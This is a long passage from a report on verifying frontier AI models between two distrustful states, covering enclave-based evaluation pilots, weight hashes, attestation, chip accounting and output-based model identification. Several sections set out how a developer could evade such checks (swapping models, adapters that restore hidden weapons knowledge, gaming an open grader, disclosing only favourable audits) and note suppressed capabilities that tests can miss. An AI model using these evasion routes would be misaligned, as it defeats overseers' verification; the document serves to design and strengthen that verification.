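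By June 2026, Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank on AI policy, had run GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave spanning eight Nvidia H200 chips. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), written for Tinfoil, the company that provided the enclave, describes the run. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, so no owner had a secret at stake. The run tested the technical setup but not the harder problem of reaching an agreement between two parties wary of each other.

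Pour Demain wanted to know whether an auditor could get grey-box access inside an enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a similar system, gives suppressed capabilities and badly removed dangerous knowledge as examples of what tests on text alone cannot reliably detect. Either would worry B, because M could score below the limit and still hold the knowledge being tested for. Pour Demain's design lets an auditor record activations (the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer), push them in a chosen direction to see how the answers change, or follow which of the model's sub-networks handle a given input. Controls at the exit restrict and monitor what the auditor takes away.

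The pilot read the activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK institute that works with vLLM, a common program for running language models. With the tool attached, the enclave slowed the model by 33–38%. Generating one token takes hundreds of separate GPU instructions, which vLLM normally records once and then replays with a single command per token. But replay skips the small pieces of code that vllm-lens uses to copy out the activations as each layer runs, so the tool turns replay off. The processor then has to send every instruction individually, and each one takes longer to send in an enclave because the hardware encrypts the traffic between processor and GPU.

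McCann-Sayles and Verma separated the two effects by timing vLLM with replay off and no tool attached:

| Set-up | Unprotected | In the enclave | Slowdown | Slowdown for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM, with replay | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Replay off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| Replay off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

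The timings in seconds appear to come from another, unnamed model, so 33.4% is the better figure for GLM-5.1. Turning replay off accounts for nearly all of the effect, and the tool itself accounts for a few points at most.

The table also shows that turning replay off slowed the model more than the enclave did. On the unprotected machine, it made the model about 3.6 times slower. An auditor who reads activations with this tool faces that slowdown on any machine, and the enclave adds another third to it. A version of the tool that turned replay off only for the layers under study would reduce both slowdowns, but nobody had built it at the time.

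### How far the 5–7% holds

McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave adds 5–7% overhead to ordinary inference without the tool. Two weeks later, also for Tinfoil, Verma and Drean (2026) found in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the overhead depends heavily on software and load. They compared protected and unprotected runs on machines with eight H200s or eight B300s (the B300 is from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation). Earlier public measurements covered only a single H100-generation GPU, except for one paper that emulated the drivers for several GPUs.

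They summarise their result as "GPU math is free," because data already on the chip is processed at full speed. The delays come from moving data between the processor and the GPU, since all of it passes through a shared staging area and has to be encrypted on one side and decrypted on the other. With software that Nvidia had adapted to this, the delay between tokens grew by as little as 1%. With standard vLLM it grew by about 30% under heavy load and by more than 100% when the machine was handling only a few requests, because each transfer then served very little work. Part of the delay comes at the end of each token, when the GPU sends the chosen token back and, in an enclave, the program that schedules the work may have to stop and wait for it. The adapted software waits in a separate thread, so the scheduler can prepare the next token in the meantime.

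*The Serialized Bridge*, research from the enclave company Phala, reports a 13–27% loss of throughput on Blackwell chips, which Phala reduced to single digits, mostly by moving the waiting to a separate thread. Phala and Tinfoil traced their high figures to the same cause. Both sell enclave services, so they had little to gain from publishing those figures.

An evaluator can stay near the low end of these ranges. B's prompts are a fixed list, so the enclave can process many at once, whereas a public chatbot has to answer people as they arrive. Even if the run took twice as long, an overnight job would finish in about a day. Loading the weights is also slower. On a B300, the speed of the usual fast route from processor to GPU fell from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11, but at the lowest speed a 744 GB file would still load in about three minutes.

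The training figures matter more for A. If A trained M inside an enclave to refuse dangerous requests, so that a signed report could connect the tested version with the public one, the enclave would take a noticeable share of the computing power. On eight H200s, Verma and Drean lost 18% of throughput when they trained all the weights of Google's Gemma 4 31B, and 32% when they trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save money. For Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s, the losses were 21% and 30%. Training fewer weights lost more throughput because each step does less arithmetic, so the crossings take up a larger share of its time.

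Verma and Drean also describe a gap in the H200's protection. When a model is spread over eight chips, the chips constantly exchange partial results over Nvidia's links. On the H200 generation these links are unencrypted, and confidential mode isolates the eight chips only as a group. The B300 encrypts the links with little loss of speed. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1 on H200s, so someone with the right equipment and access to the machine might have been able to read some of the model's intermediate results. This did not matter for a public model, but it could matter a good deal for M in a building that B controls, or for B's prompts in one that A controls.

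### Google's model and prompts that Google could not see

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model, in which both the developer and the evaluators had real secrets to protect. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) list four partners in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*: OpenMined; the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit; MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks; and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI went first, using prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's institute followed with its own. OpenMined regards this as the milestone that the 2024 trial missed, because that trial used public assets.

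The prompts really were secret. MLCommons drew them from the reserve set of AILuminate, its safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The suppliers wrote them under strict non-disclosure terms, and even the working groups that set the benchmark's criteria generally did not see them. Singapore's institute used a private set meant to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. The AILuminate prompts are the closest of the tests in these pilots to B's secret test of weapons knowledge.

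For the AVERI run, Google streamed the uncompressed weights into an enclave on its own cloud. The enclave consisted of an Intel processor and one H100 with 80 GB of memory. Google's own software served the model, and PySyft managed the submissions and approvals. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the answers, which its staff then judged. Google saw neither prompts nor answers, and neither evaluator saw the weights. This is close to the arrangement that would suit A and B.

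The published set-up gives a clue to the model's size. If all the weights were on the one chip, they take up less than 80 GB, which means fewer than 40 billion weights at 16 bits each. Google could have kept some of them in the processor's memory, so this inference isn't certain. But an honest description of the hardware will usually reveal a little about the model, and McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that labs treat even the size of the weights as highly sensitive.

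The joint technical report by Trask and colleagues, with co-authors from all five organisations, omits the scores, the number of prompts and the running time. Google DeepMind's announcement and OpenMined's account have no scores either, and OpenMined refers readers to separate posts by AVERI and MLCommons for more. Secrecy alone cannot explain the missing scores in the technical report, since one overall percentage would reveal neither the prompts nor the weights. The report is therefore evidence that real organisations can carry out the procedure together, but it contains no information about how safely Gemini answered.

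The technical reports on the 2024 and 2026 pilots both repeat Nvidia's overhead figure of under 5%, though neither team measured it. The figure is plausible for one H100 under heavy load, but the Tinfoil measurements are a better guide for anything larger.

### What the evaluators took on trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in the Gemini run, each of which would be serious between A and B.

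The first concerns Google's code. Gemini's serving software uses Google's own versions of some operations, and the team judged that replacing them with open-source ones would take too much engineering for the project. As a result, AVERI could neither read all the code nor check it against an allow-list, which Google disclosed and AVERI accepted. The serving software was designed to exchange data with the rest of the enclave through a channel between programs on the same machine, so that prompts would not need to touch a network, but the evaluators could not confirm this without reading all the code. Some of the unread code may also have run between the weights and the answers, where it could have changed the answers. Google had little reason to tamper with a pilot of one of its smaller models, but state A would have a strong reason to tamper.

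The second weakness is that outsiders cannot reproduce the operating system's builds. Outsiders have validated the build process, but only Google can generate the hash it publishes for evaluators to compare with the enclave's report.

The signature on that report is the third and probably the most serious weakness. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company could usually break an enclave's guarantees only by colluding with the chipmaker. Here the cloud company also owned the model under test, and its own services signed and verified the report. A dishonest Google might not have needed Intel's help, because it could have issued a valid-looking report for a machine that let it read the prompts. In 2024 Microsoft and Nvidia did the checking, and neither had a model or a test in the evaluation. The mediating software was not wholly independent of Google either, since Andrew Trask, the technical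 report's first author, lists affiliations with both Google and OpenMined. This weakness should be the easiest of the three to fix, because the evaluators could check the chipmaker's signature themselves or rent the enclave from a company with no part in the test.

Google had to trust AVERI's scoring. People at AVERI scored the answers after they had left the enclave, so a signed report could at most show which software produced the answers, not whether the score was correct. Google could not check the score itself because it was not allowed to see the answers. A company can accept this when nothing depends on the result, but State A is unlikely to let State B ban a model based on a score that A cannot check.

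The prototype in *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* runs an open-weight language model in a Tinfoil enclave to examine private data from two parties. Both parties first sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the code, the model's prompts and the form of the output, which can be as little as one yes or no. In one example, an AI company wants to search a customer's chats for misuse. The enclave checks the company's question against its published monitoring policy, answers the question from the chats, and screens the answer for personal data before the company sees it. A party that thinks the model has flagged it wrongly can appeal by submitting further evidence to the enclave, and a public log records every attempt.

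The same set-up could grade M's answers by instructions that A and B had both signed. A could then trace its score to an agreed program, and B could keep its prompts private. But because the grader is open, A could practise against an identical copy until it found wording that the grader misjudged, and then train M to write that way. The prototype has run only example plans, and its developers note that using it between the United States and China would require much more thought about flaws in the hardware and software.

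### The pilots side by side

| | OpenMined, Anthropic and UK institute, 2024 | Pour Demain on Tinfoil, June 2026 | Google with AVERI, then Singapore's institute, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 (public) | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion weights (public) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (secret) |
| Test material | Five rows of CAMEL-bio (public) | Tools for reading activations | Unused AILuminate prompts; Singapore's own prompts (both secret) |
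| Hardware | H100 and AMD processor on Microsoft's cloud | Eight H200s | One H100 and Intel processor on Google's cloud (AVERI run) |
| Published figures | 28 min 3 s in all, of which 1 min 11 s for transfer and computation | Slowdown of 33.4% with the tools, 6.7% without | No scores or timings in the technical report |
| Overhead of the enclave | Under 5%, cited from Nvidia | Measured | Under 5%, cited from Nvidia |
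| Left to trust | Microsoft's and Nvidia's checking services | Unencrypted links between the chips | Unread Google code, builds that outsiders cannot repeat, Google's signature, AVERI's scoring |

None of the published accounts describes an attempt by either side to cheat. The participants wanted the pilots to succeed, and when they met an obstacle they agreed to work around it, as AVERI did with Google's code. That is sensible in a pilot, but it leaves no published test of how the procedure holds up against a party trying to get around it. The evidence also comes from a small group. OpenMined took part in two of the three pilots, and Tlaie Boria, who conducted the research for the third, joined OpenMined in September 2026.

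### Agreements and plans for larger tests

In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the purpose as evaluating AI when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, and mentions national security as one possible reason. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement predates the Gemini run and contains no results.

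Hospitals and their suppliers face a similar problem with patient data, and MLCommons has worked on it for longer. Its MedPerf platform tests medical AI on records that never leave the institution holding them. According to Trask and colleagues, MedPerf has also evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside the same kind of Google enclave that hosted Gemini.

The argument for a European pilot rests on the EU's AI Act, under which independent evaluators are expected to test the most capable models. OpenMined and Pour Demain scheduled a public session in Brussels for 16 November 2026. The programme, OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), included a proposal for a European pilot and a panel with two specialists from the EU's AI Office. According to the programme, running a 744-billion-parameter model in an enclave adds 5–7% to the time for ordinary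 inference. With present tools, the overhead would be several times higher for deep audits, which are the main reason to want a European pilot.

Trask and colleagues next want to use groups of machines with encrypted connections, because the largest models no longer fit on one machine. They also want to hide the model's architecture from the evaluator, which the 2024 team had already listed as unfinished. They now see the main obstacle as the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing overhead. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* rates the enclave layer as ready for production, but the layer that would let an auditor study a model's internal signals without seeing the weights is still a design that has to be built and tested. A pilot for A and B would need both layers to work on a model of M's size.

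## Weight hashes and proof of which model is being served

An evaluation inside an enclave scores one file. State A then serves a model to the public from thousands of machines, and state B needs evidence that those machines hold the file it tested. The enclaves that run the test and those that answer the public can all hash the weights they load and put the hash in a signed report. B then only has to compare two short strings, provided that the hash covers the right things and somebody checks it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes proof of which model version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Companies also have reason to want it, since an insider could tamper with a model in service.

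### Committing to a weight file

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains commitments with the example of an insurance company whose private model has passed an audit. Customers cannot see the model but want to know that the company still uses the audited one, so the company publishes a commitment during the audit, com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the hidden data and ρ is a fresh random number. The commitment must be hiding, meaning nobody can learn anything about m from com, and binding, meaning the company cannot find different data that fits the same com.

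A can build such a commitment from a weight hash. It draws 32 random bytes, called a salt, prepends them to the weight file, and publishes the hash of the result. To open the commitment, A sends the file and the salt to an enclave, which recomputes the hash and reports whether it matches the published one.

Nobody can guess billions of weights, so the salt matters when an outsider already has a likely candidate. Without a salt, anyone holding a leaked copy of M could hash it and confirm that it was real. B has to compare the value from the test with the values from A's servers, which would be impossible if every machine used a new salt. One secret salt for each version of M would probably suit both states, because all honest servers would report the same value and outsiders without the salt could not test a candidate file against it.

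A also has to publish the commitment before it could read B's prompts. In the insurance example, the company sees the audit data before it commits, so it could choose a model to suit the data.

### Checking one block at a time

With a plain hash, a computer has to read the whole file to check any part of it. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, removes this limitation. To build one, the owner cuts the file into blocks and hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash is left. Changing any bit of the file changes this root hash.

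For a 744 GB model, the size of the one in Pour Demain's pilot if each weight takes one byte, and blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes), the numbers are:

- Blocks: 744,000,000,000 ÷ 4,096 = 181,640,625, or about 182 million.
- Levels: 2²⁷ is about 134 million and 2²⁸ about 268 million, so the tree needs 28 levels of pairing.
- Proof for one block: 28 neighbouring hashes × 32 bytes = 896 bytes.

To check a block, a computer hashes it, joins the result to the neighbouring hash, hashes the pair, and continues upwards for 28 steps. If the last result equals the root hash, the block is genuine. The computer needs the block, the root hash and 896 bytes of neighbouring hashes, but not the rest of the file.

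B could use this to spot-check a file in A's storage. If A had altered 1% of the blocks, checking 500 randomly chosen blocks would have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, chance of exposing the change, and A would have to disclose only 2 MB of its weights. The chance of catching an edit to a single block would be only about 1 in 363,000, and a correct file in storage is no evidence that a server is running it. A would also need to salt each block separately, because the proofs contain hashes of individual blocks and some blocks are guessable, such as those copied unchanged from a public model.

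### What a matching hash leaves open

If the hashes match, the two files are identical to the last bit. Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that when the file is secret, a verifier learns only that something with this hash is running, not what it does. M's hash is therefore of no use to B until a test report connects it to a score.

The hashes can also differ when the model behaves exactly as before, for example because the weights were split into a different number of files or saved in another format. Compressing the weights to fewer bits also changes the hash, and it can lower the model's scores, as it did in the Cambridge prototype. A mismatch alone therefore doesn't show whether the weights were harmlessly repackaged or the model is different. A signed conversion report like that prototype's can explain the mismatch, but B would still have to decide whether the conversion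 calls for a new test.

The more dangerous error for B is when the hash matches but users are getting something different from what was tested. Suppose A tests M alone and then serves it with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts its behaviour. The adapter could restore weapons knowledge that M lacks, and M's hash would still match. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by hashing the base model and adapter together at startup. The system uses that hash, along with the system prompt and the inputs, in the signed record of every later answer.

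Files other than the weights matter too. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service whose measured software contains the expected hashes of the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. The program that loads the model checks all three before it lets the server start. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a grant-evaluation system with separate hashes for the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs them. Separate hashes would suit A and B because a company may revise its system prompt many times without changing the weights. B could then see which part had changed and decide whether it mattered.

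### How Modelwrap puts the weights in the report

An ordinary attestation report doesn't cover the weights, because the server reads them from disk after launch. Checking a signature on the weight file first would not be enough either, because whoever controls the machine could alter the disk between the check and the loading. Tinfoil (2026) describes Modelwrap, an open-source tool that the company built to solve this problem, which works as follows:

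1. Modelwrap downloads a specified version of a model from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. It checks the files against the site's checksums, puts the folders into a standard layout, and writes everything to a read-only disk image. The standard layout ensures that anyone who repeats the process gets the same image.
2. It builds a hash tree over the image in 4 KB blocks, which gives a 32-byte root hash.
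3. Tinfoil puts the root hash in the startup command for the enclave's operating system. The chip measures that command, so the signed report covers the root hash before any weights have loaded.
4. When the server reads the weights, a part of Linux called dm-verity hashes each block and checks it against the root. If a block fails, the server gets an error message in place of the data.

To complete the check, the customer's software compares the enclave's measurement with an entry in a public log when it connects, and refuses to use the enclave if they differ (Tinfoil, 2025). The server software needs no changes, because the block checks happen below it. Android phones have used the same block-checking mechanism since 2013 to detect tampering with their system files.

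Modelwrap's tree joins hashes in groups of 128, which exactly fill a 4 KB block, so it has far fewer levels than a tree that joins them in pairs. A 744 GB image would need four levels instead of 28, so checking a block would take fewer steps, but it could mean reading 16 KB of hashes instead of 896 bytes. The hashes would take up about 5.9 GB, or 0.8% of the image, which matches the share Tinfoil measured.

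The overhead is modest. Tinfoil packaged the 554 GB model Kimi K2 in 13 minutes and 25 seconds, and at that rate a 744 GB model would take about 18 minutes. Loading from a fast disk takes about 80% longer with the checks, but the model normally loads only once, when the server starts, and then runs at full speed.

Anyone can rebuild the image of a public model and compare root hashes. With a private model, the owner builds the image, and users can confirm only that they are served the same image each time. The owner can also encrypt the disk and release the key only to an enclave that has passed attestation, which keeps the weights secret from Tinfoil as well. This arrangement would suit A, and B would rely on the test report to learn what the root hash stands for.

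Once the weights are in the chip's memory, dm-verity no longer protects them. B then depends on the enclave to keep intruders out and on the measured software not to change the weights. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) shows how this can fail (TEE is another term for a secure enclave). The security company Trail of Bits audited the system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages with AI and found that it loaded some configuration files after the measurement. An insider could have used one of these files to run malicious code inside the enclave, and the attestation would still have passed. In a model server, such code could replace the weights after the check. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them severe, and Meta fixed this one before launch.

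### What other designs cover

Most work on confidential AI services aims to protect the customer's data or the owner's weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design that protects both. The weights are stored encrypted, and the enclave contains a general-purpose loader with no secrets. The loader sends its attestation report to a key service, which checks the report and returns the decryption key in a form that only that enclave can read. All parties can read the loader's source code and rebuild the loader from it.

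A would probably be satisfied with this, but B would not. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that one loader can serve many models and may rarely need to change. So a report that covers only the loader would be identical for M and for a stronger model that A had substituted. The loader would have to hash the weights after decrypting them and add the hash to the report. Imamura sketches this arrangement for a secret model behind an open-source server, where the verifier can trust the hash because it has read the code that computes it.

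The large providers do not yet offer customers this kind of proof. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed four of them in September 2026 and found that neither Google's nor Amazon's model API exposed enclave-protected inference, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any. The review still rates it a near-term option. The hardware is already in commercial use, and providers could comply if a regulator required it within two or three years.

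In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which has already revealed one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it considers the earlier name, "provable inference", too narrow. It presents the project as a safeguard for its own systems, and B would need a way to check the signatures for itself.

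Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, lets customers of one of its services check the enclave before they send any data. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the evidence covers the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the inference software, the rules on which containers may run, and the GPU's firmware and driver. The client software either checks this evidence itself or relies on a token from Intel that expires within minutes, and it refuses to connect if anything fails to match. The weights are not on the list. Cohere's software may check them when it loads them, which a customer could find out from the published source code. B cannot conclude from the attestation page alone that a particular model is running.

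The Weight Custody Manifest, from the confidential-computing company OPAQUE, comes closer to what A and B need. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service both sign this file, which names the weights and lists the serving software approved to use them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The serving enclave requests a single-use challenge from the key service and returns evidence from the processor and, if the manifest requires it, from the GPU. The key service checks the signatures, the software's measurement and whether the manufacturer has revoked any of the chip's certificates, then releases the key to that enclave alone. The enclave must renew its permission regularly or stop serving and wipe the key.

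The public demonstration is an ordinary Python program that uses synthetic attestation reports and a placeholder key and loads no weights, so it contains no hardware evidence. In a run that Imran Siddique of OPAQUE describes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the program released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. The 91 public test cases also passed, but they use synthetic certificates and leave out the GPU's cryptographic checks. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, so the evidence on real hardware is the company's own account.

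### An audit that found the weights outside the report

Venice, an AI service, offers a tier that encrypts prompts all the way to an enclave. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar, who wrote a program that connects users to this tier, reports on an August 2026 audit that tested what its attestation covered. The enclave that decrypts the prompts had a valid report from an Intel chip, and the audit confirmed the chain of checks as far as the next machine. But the measured claims did not include the serving software or the model weights, so Venice could have changed the model without changing the evidence that users saw.

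Bednar found other gaps in the same chain. The enclave built its code at startup, so the report did not establish exactly which program ran. Someone might also have inserted a remote login key, which the attestation would not have shown. The system recorded its checks on the next machine but did not stop if one failed. Bednar still considers the arrangement much better evidence than a promise not to log prompts. That seems fair for privacy, but the attestation provided almost no evidence of which model was being served.

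A public registry, *Is private inference real yet?*, retests several such services every day. In a copy from May 2026, 21 of its 22 entries had a gap, though some of those models were just offline or no longer offered. The one entry that passed was a Venice model, but none of the registry's automatic checks looks for a hash of the weights. The registry also records a substitution on 5 May 2026, when a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 would have gone to Qwen3.5-122B. A client program detected this by comparing the two names. An operator who wanted to hide a substitution could avoid this check by keeping the old name.

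| Design | Covered by the signed report | Are the weights covered? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelwrap | Enclave software and root hash | Yes, with a check on every read from disk | Service in use; timings for three models |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | General-purpose loader | Only if the loader adds their hash | Design document |
| Cohere | Firmware, kernel, inference software, container rules, GPU | Not listed | Service in use |
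| Weight Custody Manifest | Serving software | Named in the signed manifest | Tests on synthetic evidence; OPAQUE's own hardware runs |
| Venice | Parts of the route to the GPU | No | Bednar's audit |

### From the tested file to the served file

B tests the version of M without trained-in refusals, and the public gets the version with them. Let T be the root hash of the tested version and P the root hash of the public one. B needs three signed reports:

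- The test report links T and the hash of B's prompts to the score.
- The training report shows that refusal training in an enclave turned the file with hash T into the file with hash P.
- The serving report, which a server issues when a client connects, contains P, the hash of the system prompt, and the client's random number.

B checks that T is the same in the test and training reports, and that P is the same in the training and serving reports. If both match, the score belongs to the model that the server has loaded. Imamura uses a similar cross-check to stop a dishonest owner from combining a good test report for one model with a serving report for another. The prototype audits a short Python program and involves no language model. In the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, the serving enclave makes the comparison itself. It can also sign a record linking each answer to the model, the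 prompt and the audit result, and a user could later show that record to a regulator.

All the enclaves must compute the hash the same way. A plain hash of the weight file and the root hash of a Modelwrap image would differ even for identical weights, so A has to package M before the test and use the same package everywhere.

The serving report covers only the machine that issued it. If B's inspectors always connected from known addresses, A could send them to servers running the claimed model and send everyone else to servers running a different one. B could connect as an anonymous customer, but it would be safer if the app on every user's device checked P automatically, as Tinfoil's client does. A then couldn't single out the inspectors, and any user might discover a substitution. This check works only if A does not control the app, or if outsiders can read its code and rebuild it.

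### What happens when the model changes

Companies update their models often, and even a tiny update changes the hash. Suppose A retrains M and wants to serve the new version, with hash P2. The old score doesn't apply to P2, because B's report covers only P. The strictest rule would require a new test before any server may load P2. During the changeover, B would accept both hashes for a fixed period, then treat P as unapproved. The renewals in the Weight Custody Manifest could enforce the deadline, since a server with the old version would lose its key.

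The two states may not want to run a new test after every small update. A could instead perform the update in an enclave and submit a report on the data used and the amount of training, and the states could agree that the old score still applies if the update is below a certain size. But A could reach a much more capable model through many small updates, each below the limit. The limit would therefore have to apply to the total change since the last full test, and B would need an unbroken chain of reports from that test to the present version.

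Imamura also notes that an owner can run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. Suppose the limit is 50% and M's true score is 52.2%, about one standard error too high on a test with 500 questions. M would pass by luck about 16% of the time. If A could submit ten nearly identical versions, each with its own hash, and B drew fresh questions for each, at least one would pass more than 80% of the time. The agreement should therefore limit the number of submissions or require a public record of every test, including failures.

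An old test report may also become invalid even if M has not changed. If someone finds a flaw in the chip's firmware, the manufacturer can revoke the affected version, and reports signed under it will no longer pass the check. A would have to repeat the test on a repaired machine.

### Copies on machines that B never sees

Genuine reports and matching hashes still give B no evidence for the completeness claim, that no other model is in wide use. A could run a far more capable model on other machines that issue no reports. B cannot infer anything from a missing report unless it knows which machines exist and what each should be doing. Checks that use only outputs have the same limitation, because B cannot query a model it has no access to.

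Encryption doesn't close this gap. Siddique says the Weight Custody Manifest "protects the model from the customer," but in the agreement between A and B, B distrusts the builder. A trained M and normally has an unencrypted copy, which it can run anywhere without asking for a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention training especially dangerous models inside an enclave so that even the owner never holds readable weights. That might control copies of M, but A could still train another model elsewhere.

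B would need an account of A's chips. Attestation partly helps, because each report traces back to one chip's key, so B can count the chips serving P. A would also have to declare its remaining chips and provide evidence of how it uses them, including those training models, doing research or sitting idle. Scher and Thiergart describe the last step as adding up the verified uses and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. If too little is left over for a violation, the account is complete.

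Even a small margin of error leaves room for many copies of a large model. Pour Demain ran its 744-billion-weight model on eight chips. If A declared 100,000 chips and B could account for 95% of their time, the remaining 5%, equivalent to 5,000 chips, could run 625 copies of a model that size. If B could account for 99%, the rest could still run 125 copies. Agreements on the scale that Baker and colleagues have in mind, with thousands of chips running for months, could perhaps tolerate a 1% error, but a secret model that needs only a few dozen chips would go undetected.

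Scher and Thiergart rate this kind of accounting as moderately feasible within a year, but warn that declared and actual use can differ for innocent reasons. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might declare 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, leaving a third of the work unexplained. An operator hiding a secret model could give the same explanation. To reduce this uncertainty, Baker and colleagues propose installing power meters and other sensors in data centres and rerunning samples of the work on a separate cluster that both sides trust. They list the sensors and the methods for estimating a chip's expected workload as unsolved problems. At the 2026 workshop, Baker also outlined tests of whether a chip's memory has room for anything undeclared, based on questions about the memory's contents or proof that the operator has erased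 it.

All of this applies only to chips B knows about. Baker and colleagues propose relying on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies to find hidden data centres.

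## Identifying a model from its outputs

Signed serving reports require an enclave on every machine that serves the public. The answers users receive are also evidence of which model is running, and anyone with an account can collect them. If that model is M, its answers should resemble those from a copy of M that B trusts. Comparing answers is harder than comparing hashes, because M can give different answers to the same prompt.

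### Why one model gives different answers

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Anyone who knows the random number generator's starting number, or seed, can repeat these choices.

Rounding errors are harder to reproduce. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.1) − 100 comes to 0, but (100 − 100) + 0.1 comes to 0.1. On a GPU, the order depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip is processing together, which changes from moment to moment. These tiny differences occasionally swap the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores, and from there the answers can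 diverge completely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. The software always took the highest-scoring token, which removes the random choice, but the runs still produced 80 different answers.

Thinking Machines also showed how to prevent most of this variation by using GPU programs whose results do not depend on the other requests in the batch. As long as the model, software and chip stay the same, a verifier can rerun a prompt once and expect an identical answer. Karvonen and colleagues still expect verifiers to need statistical methods, because commercial services use several kinds of GPU and their own software. Two states could agree on one chip and one set of programs, but A would then have to run its whole public service on them.

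### Comparing answers with a reference

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024) send each prompt several times to a service and to a reference copy, then count the positions at which two answers contain the same token. If the service runs the reference model, its answers should agree with reference answers about as often as reference answers agree with each other. Less agreement suggests a different model. To see how large a gap chance could produce, the tester can pool all the answers, shuffle them into two random groups many times, and measure the gap each time.

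A test by Gao and colleagues detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model in a median of 77.4% of trials, with 25 prompts, about ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's open Llama models, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of Perplexity's version of an 8-billion-weight Llama differed from those of Meta's file about as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

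*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers providers who try to avoid detection by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, or by recognising well-known test questions and answering those with the genuine model. In the paper's experiments, the agreement test detected an 8-bit copy of a smaller model less than 20% of the time, even when the copy answered every request. Asking the model its name did not help much either, because models usually named only their family and developer, and a hidden instruction to claim another name generally worked.

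The 2026 audits concentrate on resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, whose services 187 research papers had used. They tested 24 model offerings from three resellers with LLMmap, which sends specially written prompts and matches the replies against a database of known models. Eleven offerings failed. At two resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. When the team tested LLMmap on services whose models they knew, about 3% of honest ones failed, so 24 honest offerings would produce less than one failure on average. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the limits of a model's knowledge, reports mismatches at 7 of 28 reseller offerings.

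Passing an identity check did not guarantee that a model behaved the same way. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the LLMmap check, yet their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, against 84% for Google's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning time to save money. In the case of A and B, the public version could instead outperform the tested one, if A tested M with little reasoning time and gave the public more.

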